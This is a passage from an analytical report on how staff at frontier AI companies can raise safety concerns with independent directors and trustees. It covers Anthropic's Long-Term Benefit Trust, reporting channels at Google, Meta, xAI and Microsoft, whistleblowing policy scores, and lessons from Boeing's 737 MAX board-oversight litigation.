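Staff feedback will not catch every problem. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. If employees had made the same criticism earlier, it had not led Anthropic to change the section before METR received it.

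### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

The best-known warning from inside Anthropic in 2026 was Jacob Coxon's letter on X explaining why he had resigned that September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a CBS News interview that month, he compared AI development to science fiction films such as *Terminator*.

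On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He said companies were building AI the way start-ups do, breaking things and fixing them later, and that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" (Izaguirre 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

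It is unclear whether Coxon raised his concerns inside Anthropic before he resigned, for example with managers, in the general forum or with a director. The RSP reporting channel would have been a poor fit because his published complaints were about an industry racing to build something it cannot control, and a company can take part in that race without breaking its own safety policy. An investigator who received his letter as a noncompliance report could correctly have closed it as unsubstantiated.

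Going public drew a response from three rival companies, which a report to an RSO could not have done. Within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon was not solely responsible, since hundreds of employees at the leading companies had signed a letter about slowing down in July.

Anthropic's rules left Coxon some freedom to speak, because section 4 promises not to impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in any way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise does not release staff from confidentiality, so it helps a person with an opinion about the company's direction more than one with evidence of a specific failure. One of the bills before the city council would offer people with such evidence a share of any penalties recovered from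 an AI company after they reported a violation. A researcher who could prove that a company had broken the law might qualify, but someone giving a warning as general as Coxon's would not.

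## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and what its trustees can learn from staff

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's board, so an employee who has lost confidence in both managers and directors might want to write to a trustee. Anthropic describes no way to do this in the reporting rules of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or in its main public explanation of the trust. The trustees receive a lot of information, but nearly all of it comes from the company.

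### Five trustees and one share

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. Three lawyers who designed it for Anthropic wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that Delaware law allows such trusts. They said this one has the same aim as the company, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the lawyers did not mention employees.

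Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The trustees now choose their own successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other members as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who joined in October.

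The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic had announced him as a trustee only that January. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper. But an employee thinking of confiding in a trustee would have to consider that the trustee might soon become a senior manager at the company, and a promise of confidentiality would need to cover that case.

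### Four of the seven board seats

The trust's power over the board comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no vote on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits.

The LessWrong contributor loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each board seat in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat that the trust fills had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Investors had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

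With that seat empty, three of the six directors were the trust's, and the chief executive broke ties under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time. The trust was entitled to a majority but lacked one for more than four months because the trustees had not filled the seat. They may have been looking for the right person, and the upcoming share sale probably complicated the search. The vacancy also left staff with one fewer independent director to approach.

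Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and the first trades valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Buyers got very little say in how the company is run. The seven co-founders jointly own one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. This share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share held by the trust has no similar expiry provision.

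Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust controls most board seats, so it is exempt from some requirements, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating committee. An arrangement meant to keep the board independent of investors has therefore given an executive more influence over who joins it, at least for the seats the trust does not fill.

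The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed to the board by the trust. They would be sensible recipients for a researcher's complaint about a rushed test, but the RSP does not direct any complaints to them specifically.

### What the trustees receive

The trustees' rights to information come from the RSP, the certificate of incorporation and a separate agreement between the trustees and the company. In April 2026 Anthropic added the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

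| What the trustees get | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Regular safety briefings | Anthropic |
| Risk Reports, with staff feedback on the drafts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), after they approve the report |
| Consultation before the RSP changes | Anthropic, whose board then approves the change |
| Advance notice of certain major actions | Anthropic |
| Answers to the trustees' own requests | Anthropic, which may withhold some material |
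| Outside reviews of Risk Reports | Reviewers whom the trustees approve, relying on access that Anthropic provides |

Outside reviews are the best of these for finding what management has missed or played down. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports found a mistaken answer about training in 2025 and a poorly supported conclusion in 2026. But trustees need a reason to ask for a review, and a confident Risk Report doesn't give them one.

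The trustees' right to make requests could be more useful than it sounds. The lawyers' article for the Harvard Law School Forum describes a "broad power" to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons that seem reasonable, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work whose burden would clearly far outweigh its value. A trustee could ask for the full text of the complaints that staff had filed about the RSP, while directors are promised only a quarterly update. A trustee could also ask for an hour with the team that ran the biological weapon tests.

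The lawyers mentioned "information or resources" but did not specify whether this power includes talking to employees, or who decides if the trustees think a refusal is unjustified. OpenAI's agreement with California covers both points. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic, in its 2023 explanation, mentioned the trust having its own staff or budget. If the trustees wanted a technical adviser, they would probably have to ask the company to provide or pay for one.

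### Whether an employee can reach a trustee

Anthropic has no known published procedure for an employee to take a concern to a trustee. The RSP's reporting rules do not list trustees as recipients. Anthropic's 2023 explanation and the lawyers' article both cover how trustees relate to directors and stockholders, but not how they relate to staff. The certificate of incorporation, as loops describes it, entitles the trust to notice of certain company actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but those notices also come from the company.

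There may be unpublished arrangements for trustees to hear from staff. The trust agreement would be the natural place for them, but it was not public when loops wrote on 7 October. A *Wall Street Journal* article two weeks later, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed. Trustees may also meet employees informally, and staff may know of an address for contacting trustees that outsiders don't. If such an address exists, Anthropic would lose little by publishing it. Outsiders could then judge whether the trustees hear from anyone but management, and new employees wouldn't have to ask around.

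The closest thing the RSP has to a staff route to the trustees is feedback on draft Risk Reports. The trustees receive that feedback only after the chief executive and the RSO have seen it and approved the report, which could be far too late for the researcher with ten days until a launch.

An employee can e-mail any of the four trustees, who are all well known and have jobs or reputations outside Anthropic, but the company might treat the e-mail as a leak. The trust is legally separate from the company, and a trustee is neither a director nor an employee. It is therefore unclear whether a message to a trustee would count as internal whistleblowing, which California law protects, or as a disclosure to a private third party. After three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, a careful employee would want the answer in writing first. Anthropic could provide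 it in one sentence stating that staff may give trustees confidential information about safety.

Before each Risk Report, the trustees could also ask for the kind of private conversations with staff that Anthropic allowed METR in 2025.

### Who can overrule the trustees

People who doubt that the trust is a serious check on Anthropic usually point first to the stockholders' power to change it. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company argued that the design was experimental and might turn out badly. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that a supermajority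 of investors could terminate the trust. loops found nothing in the certificate that would let stockholders override the trustees, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

The listing probably makes the founders more important here than outside investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if they had the employees' support. Anthropic planned to issue its staff a special Class E stock that votes only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, employees formally help decide whether the trustees get their way, although they have no published way to tell the trustees anything.

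Anthropic's trustees have a self-interested reason to get to know the staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against a board that had told them almost nothing. The trustees would be in a similar position if they removed directors over a safety failure and the founders objected. Employees who had never heard from a trustee, and whose shares were falling, would have little reason to side with the trust.

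The case for the trust is also substantial. The founders' 50.1% does not count in electing the trust's four directors, and ordinary investors cannot vote on them. If a delayed model hurt the share price, an angry hedge fund would therefore have no obvious way to replace a majority of the board. The trustees themselves have no equity to lose. Removing their powers would take a supermajority, and doing so during a safety dispute would be very public.

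Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He seems right about character, which also affects how much trustees learn. A determined trustee could use a right to make requests to find out a great deal, but a passive one could sit through the briefings and never learn that anyone disagreed.

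It is also unclear whether the trust can stop a particular decision. The article in Bilanz described it as able to block important ones, but Frazier had not seen any explicit rule about who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The 2023 accounts mention notice of major actions rather than a veto, so for most decisions the trust would have to work through the directors it elects. One exception is that the trust must approve a Risk Report that justifies going ahead mainly because competitors already pose similar risks. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure that the leadership had an incentive to evaluate models carefully, and never expected them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. If somebody cuts a test short to meet a launch date, that is evidence about the leadership's incentives.

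### Knowing when to replace a director

Suppose the RSO and the chief executive decide that the biological tests were good enough, and the trustees' next briefing describes them that way. The trustees would have no reason to doubt the briefing, so they would not think of removing four directors, though they could do so immediately.

Even if the researcher reached the trustees, removing directors would be slow. The trustees would have to establish that the researcher was right and that the directors had failed to act, then find replacements and wait for the new board to deal with management. Filling Kreps's seat took more than four months with no crisis under way. The model would have been on sale for most of the time this process took.

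Advice works faster, because the chair of the trust could telephone Hastings the same day, and a director is likely to listen to somebody who can remove him. In practice, most of the trust's influence may come from conversations like this. But the trustees also need to know that there is something to raise, and to understand it well enough not to be put off by a confident answer from management.

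The current trustees might find that second part difficult. Mowshowitz sees the trust as focused on good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas the original five included Christiano. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and would know how to question an experiment, and Bernanke has seen institutions misjudge rare disasters. But neither could be expected to notice that an evaluation had left out a standard technique for drawing out what a model can do, and Anthropic's staff are the people best able to explain this to them.

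If the trustees regularly used their right to make requests, it would help them check a warning discreetly, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023. If they routinely asked for test plans and raw results before major launches, another request would not attract attention. A trustee who received a worried e-mail could then check it against the results without revealing that anyone had written.

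## Routes to the board at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google staff can write to independent directors about misconduct by the company's most senior people, using an address in its public code of conduct. At Meta and xAI, the available evidence suggests that most complaints go to managers, lawyers and executives. Microsoft's arrangements for AI concerns are less clear. All four laboratories are part of businesses that do much more than build AI, so the directors with the final say have many other responsibilities.

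### A letter to Alphabet's Audit Committee

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. In its code of conduct, Google tells staff with a concern to contact their manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline. Contractors and interns can also use the helpline. Alphabet accepts anonymous reports through the helpline, but warns that anonymous reporters must check back for questions because nobody can contact them.

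Google staff "may also notify" the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board if their concern is about misconduct by the chief executive, someone who reports directly to the chief executive, or a Senior Vice President. They do this by post and can remain anonymous. Unlike Anthropic's rule for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, Google's rule covers the chief executive.

The letter, marked "Workplace Concern", goes to Google's headquarters, but the code does not specify who opens it. If a company lawyer does, the route to the board is not direct. The word "misconduct" is another obstacle. If a Senior Vice President approved a launch after shallow tests for biological weapon risks, a researcher who objected would have to argue that this was misconduct and not just poor judgment.

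Google's ordinary channels accept reports of suspected violations of the code, the law or any other company policy. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind indicated that its whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. That would include the shallow tests, but outsiders cannot read the internal policies behind this assurance.

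### Who oversees AI risk at Alphabet

Alphabet guarantees that its directors will hear staff complaints about accounting, but not about AI models. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* requires the committee's independent directors to receive all relevant complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing, including anonymous ones. A Google DeepMind researcher who questions how a model was tested for weapons risks has no assurance that these directors will find out.

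Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, whose charter dates from October 2025, is most likely responsible for AI risk. Its members are independent directors who help the board oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. These would include the risks from a dangerous model, although the charter does not mention AI. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact the committee personally at any time, but the charter does not give other employees a similar right.

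The committee can ask any employee to attend a meeting, and it can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have as clear a right to outside expertise. The same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both committees, so a letter to the Audit Committee would also reach the people who oversee risk.

A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. SHARE, a Canadian investor group, pointed out that the board had removed civil and human rights from that committee's remit in October 2025. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that its new committee provides "specialized focus" on regulatory and operational risks. Adding AI to either charter would take little effort, and a researcher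 would then know which directors were responsible.

Google also has internal bodies with oversight roles, but they are not independent of management. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A researcher who objected to a launch there would be asking the people who decide on it to reconsider. The company's AGI Futures Council advises the board and management on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Its members include senior managers as well as Alphabet directors, which creates the same problem that OpenAI's safety committee had while Sam Altman was a member.

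Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for managing severe risks from its models, gives staff little help in finding a route to the board. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without explaining them, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly calls it thin. The framework might still help a researcher prove a breach. Google DeepMind commits to assessing a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external release, with an exception for some low-risk releases. Skipping the assessment would therefore usually be a breach, but doing it badly might not be, because the company promises only to "seek to" use appropriate testing methods.

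### A laboratory inside a much larger company

Alphabet's directors oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars as well as AI, which is the whole business at OpenAI and Anthropic. A concern from Google DeepMind normally has to get past the laboratory's leaders and then Google's before it reaches the directors, and it seems less important at each stage. The shareholder proposal put Alphabet's capital spending on AI in 2025 at more than $75 billion, and directors reviewing sums that large may never hear that a test took two days instead of ten.

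Giving the laboratory its own board would not fully solve this. A parent company that owns a laboratory outright can normally replace the laboratory's directors, so they could advise or delay the parent but not resist it for long. A staff reporting route therefore has to reach the parent's board, which has the final say.

Codes of conduct can make it harder for a subsidiary's employees to reach the parent company's board. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* instructs employees of subsidiaries to follow their own employer's code. This matters little at Google, whose code includes the address of Alphabet's committee. In another group of companies, the subsidiary's code might only explain how to report to its own management, and wouldn't tell employees how to contact the parent's directors.

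Belonging to a large listed company has advantages too. Alphabet has an internal audit department, whose head meets the chair of the Audit Committee separately at least once a quarter. This resembles what Schuett proposed for AI developers. But the committee's charter does not mention AI models, so it is unclear whether the auditors ever examine Google DeepMind's safety tests.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

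Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy with staff and summarises it in its code of conduct, but does not publish it. Meta told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it was developing a further protocol for AI. This would let staff anonymously report breaches of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

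All of these reports would go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta did not mention any independent director. Even a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had overruled the safety team would go to that officer. The existing policy may let staff bypass these recipients. As a listed company, Meta also has an audit committee, but a researcher worried about a rushed test would need to know whether it accepts complaints about anything besides the accounts.

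SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI, like Google DeepMind, is now owned by a larger company. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, so a complaint about him would have to go to directors who also work with him on rockets and satellites.

The best evidence about xAI's channels is its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which predate the sale. Of the types of concern the survey listed, xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations as covered by its whistleblowing policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes xAI's Risk Management Framework among its 12 policies. By xAI's answers, staff could not rely on the whistleblowing policy to report a breach of that framework unless the breach was also illegal. The company appears to have listed managers, human resources, lawyers and government agencies as recipients of reports, but no directors. It allowed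 anonymous reports but specified no technical protection for the reporter's identity. SpaceX may have changed these arrangements since, and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

Microsoft has also published a framework for its most capable models, according to METR. The Future of Life Institute cites the company as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing, which can include publishing annual statistics, but does not give it a score as it does the others. Neither organisation establishes which Microsoft directors oversee AI risk, or whether an engineer could write to them about a launch that was hasty but legal. This matters in practice because, if Hagey's account of the GPT-4 tests in India is right, Microsoft employees may have known that the company was going ahead without the joint safety panel's approval.

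### Scores that depend on the companies' own word

The survey of November 2025 included 16 questions on whistleblowing. Companies had to explain who ran their reporting system, which concerns it covered, who could receive a report, how quickly they replied and which kinds of retaliation they prohibited. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered these questions. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped them, and Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to respond to the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

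For its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the Future of Life Institute combined the answers with public documents and scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good system. It repeated the exercise in 2026. A company gets 0 for a feature if there is no information about it, so a zero does not prove that the feature is missing.

| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Channel for reports about senior executives, 2025 | The same channel, 2026 | Main evidence in 2026 |
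|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7 | 0 | Published policy |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 10 | Published policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | Company survey |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 5 | 0 | Harassment policy and company survey |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Company survey from 2025 |

Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey. Its mark for provisions specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8, although it was still developing the protocol for reporting breaches of its AI framework. Meta may well have improved, but part of the increase is probably due to how much it told the institute.

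Some score changes are hard to explain. Google reported in 2026 that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its overall score rose by 0.7. OpenAI's score for two-way contact with anonymous reporters fell from 10 to 0, even though its Integrity Line allows such contact. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, although AIWI had found none in the same policy. Anthropic's 0 for such a channel predates its July 2026 rule on reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

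Given these inconsistencies, a one-point difference between two companies means very little. The gap between xAI and the rest is large enough to take seriously, though it also depends partly on what the companies chose to disclose. Google's 10 for complaints about executives is among the more reliable marks because anyone can look up the postal address.

The Future of Life Institute also examined how companies had treated people who spoke up, evidence that relies less on the companies' own reports. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute concluded that this undermined Meta's reasonable scores for its written policy. An AI engineer has claimed before a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him for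 protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Neither case shows what would happen to someone who wrote privately to a director, but employees considering it will probably have heard of both.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

AIWI wants every AI company to make its whistleblowing policy public. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, distinguishes two levels of transparency. Level 1 requires a company to publish its full policy, including who is protected, what they can report, who investigates and how long the process takes. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and surveys of whether staff trust the process.

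In June 2026 AIWI's table covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. AIWI placed only OpenAI at Level 1 and none of the six at Level 2. The Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic's policy as public as well. AIWI may not have updated its table, or may have considered a policy limited to one safety framework too narrow to qualify.

AIWI argues that publishing reporting procedures would not put companies at a competitive disadvantage, because the procedures contain no trade secrets. AIWI's Karl Koch told Transformer that one company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he would not name the company while he was still trying to work with it. Alphabet and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

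AIWI cites a study of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which ranked Google among the bottom three. In the Future of Life Institute's index, however, Google is close to the top. The studies may have measured different things, or Google may do well in the index because other AI companies do badly.

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. It reported that a large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One insider was "not well-informed" about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected an official report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

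AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or break the answers down by company. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are also more likely than their colleagues to distrust their employer. The interviews therefore cannot establish how common these worries are, but they do identify a practical benefit of publishing a policy, which is that employees can read it at home without a manager learning of their interest.

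Staff may have a route to the board even if their company has no public policy. Google DeepMind's internal rules may be as good as its survey answers suggest, and Meta's staff can read a policy that outsiders can't. Publishing a policy also doesn't prevent the subtle consequences that one of AIWI's interviewees feared. AIWI suggests that companies detect these by publishing what happens to people after they report, including the share who have since left.

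## Boeing, audit committee hotlines and the evidence on internal reporting

AI developers publish little about how staff use their reporting channels, so the best evidence comes from older industries. The closest parallel is Boeing, where directors never heard engineers' doubts about an aircraft whose crashes later killed 346 people.

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases new flight software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly forced the nose down. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let their main claim go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that early stage she had to accept the stockholders' allegations as true,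 and the parties settled before a trial. But many of the allegations rest on Boeing's own minutes and e-mails.

### Complaints that stopped at middle management

In 2013 Boeing engineers proposed a feature that would have detected a false reading from the sensor. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable if that one sensor failed. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When the manager later told him that the military had shut down operations over far less, the programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". The manager retired soon afterwards. Some complaints like this one reached senior management, but according to Zurn none reached the board.

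Safety complaints at Boeing went to its Safety Review Board, a group of mid-level managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer. This group had no link to the board of directors, which had five committees, none of them responsible for aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general, but it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of development and when regulators grounded it. The directors also did not get regular safety reports. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, sent them a monthly summary, but it covered the business and its competitors.

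OpenAI's directors learned about the GPT-4 tests in India because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. Boeing's directors had a similar opportunity to hear from staff when they toured a factory in Everett, Washington, in June 2018, around the time the manager in Renton was raising the alarm. Nothing in the opinion suggests that any worker there took a director aside.

The board learned little more after the first crash. Muilenburg waited a week before e-mailing the directors to say the fleet was safe, and he didn't mention MCAS. The directors' first call about the crash was optional. At their December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. The Audit Committee's papers that month included a chart of substantiated complaints under eight headings, including "Safety, Health & Environmental" and "Sexual Harassment". Directors could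 not have told from the chart whether a safety complaint was about a slippery floor or a flight control system. On 25 February 2019, 13 days before the second crash, the board decided to put off any investigation of its own.

Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash.

### The duty to try

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty to monitor it, which courts usually call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so their directors have this duty. A board can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring it. The law does not prescribe a design for the system, but directors must, as Zurn put it, "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set one up.

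Stockholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Showing that the directors were careless or that the system worked badly isn't enough. But courts expect more rigorous oversight of a risk that is "mission critical" to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's Supreme Court applied this to an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, and whose board had left food safety entirely to management.

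Zurn found the Boeing allegations remarkably similar. The complaint said the board had no safety committee, no schedule for discussing safety and no rule requiring management to report on it. It also said managers knew of warning signs and did not pass them on, which Zurn treated as further evidence that the board had no system for monitoring safety. The directors argued that they had followed the government's certification of the aircraft. Zurn answered that meeting a regulator's minimum requirements does not show that a board was monitoring safety itself. She also allowed the plaintiffs to pursue their claim that the directors had ignored the first crash as a warning.

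A developer of advanced AI would struggle to deny that safety is critical to its business, especially if its stated mission is to build AI safely. But Zurn noted that outside authorities regulated aircraft safety, and until recently few laws covered how a company tests an AI model. A claim about a hasty but legal evaluation would therefore be weaker. Normally only stockholders can bring such a case, on the company's behalf, so the duty gives an employee no right to a hearing.

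The duty also does not require a staff reporting route. Zurn treated Boeing's lack of one as making the absence of board monitoring worse, but did not say it would have been a breach by itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board would probably each count as an attempt at board monitoring.

A direct route changes a director's legal position, because a director who has read a detailed warning can no longer claim not to have known. A cautious director might therefore prefer a management summary to the original e-mail. This may help explain why boards rarely ask to see more reports from staff, but it would be a short-sighted preference, since Boeing's directors were sued partly because so little information had reached them.

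### What Boeing changed

Boeing's board began changing its safety oversight before the court ruled. In April 2019 it set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed aircraft, although only one director attended more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. In September it approved a safety organisation inside the company, whose duties included investigating anonymous concerns from employees. The organisation's head reported to both Boeing's chief engineer and the Aerospace Safety Committee, so staff complaints had a route to the directors for the first time.

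Under the November 2021 settlement, insurers for Boeing's directors and executives agreed to pay the company $237.5 million, less the stockholders' legal costs, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021). In FPPA's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021), one of the two pension funds that led the case called it the largest recovery of its kind in Delaware's courts. But it was little more than 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing, which Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put at over $20 billion.

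Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the stockholders' lawyers, lists the other terms. Boeing had to appoint another director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on its board. Its chief safety officer and chief compliance officer had to report to the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing also had to run an ombudsperson programme for five years so that staff could raise safety concerns with somebody neutral.

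The ombudsperson reports to the chief safety officer. In 2021 that officer reported to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The stockholders had sued because staff complaints never reached the directors, and the settlement gave staff a new channel to a manager. The mandatory reports to the committee partly make up for this, but the directors would still be reading the safety officer's account.

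The programme may also be narrower than the general channel for Boeing employees that FPPA described. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reported that it was for engineers who check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These engineers work for Boeing, but the FAA delegates some of its own decisions to them. The programme was for this group when Boeing started it in 2022.

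### Whether Boeing staff trusted the new channels

In 2020 Congress ordered a review of safety management at Boeing by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven staff surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but interviewees, including engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

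Boeing launched an online portal called Speak Up in 2019 for confidential reports. The panel found that staff distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Report Slams Boeing's Safety Culture as 'Inadequate and Confusing'*. But the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate the report. Boeing had moved the FAA's delegated engineers out of its business units. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but didn't remove them, because managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reported that many employees worried about what would happen to them if they raised a problem that could delay a delivery. Some also doubted that reporting would change anything, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared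 to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

The panel had no comparable interviews from before the crashes, so its findings cannot show whether trust was rising or falling. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Unions had run some of the surveys, and their members may have had other grievances. Even so, five years after the second crash, many people at Boeing still thought speaking up was risky, even though the company had built most of what its critics asked for.

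The Department of Justice reached a similar view when it determined that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX, partly by failing to connect its ethics and compliance programme sufficiently with its safety and quality programmes. OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns under separate procedures, so it could have the same problem when one event involves both.

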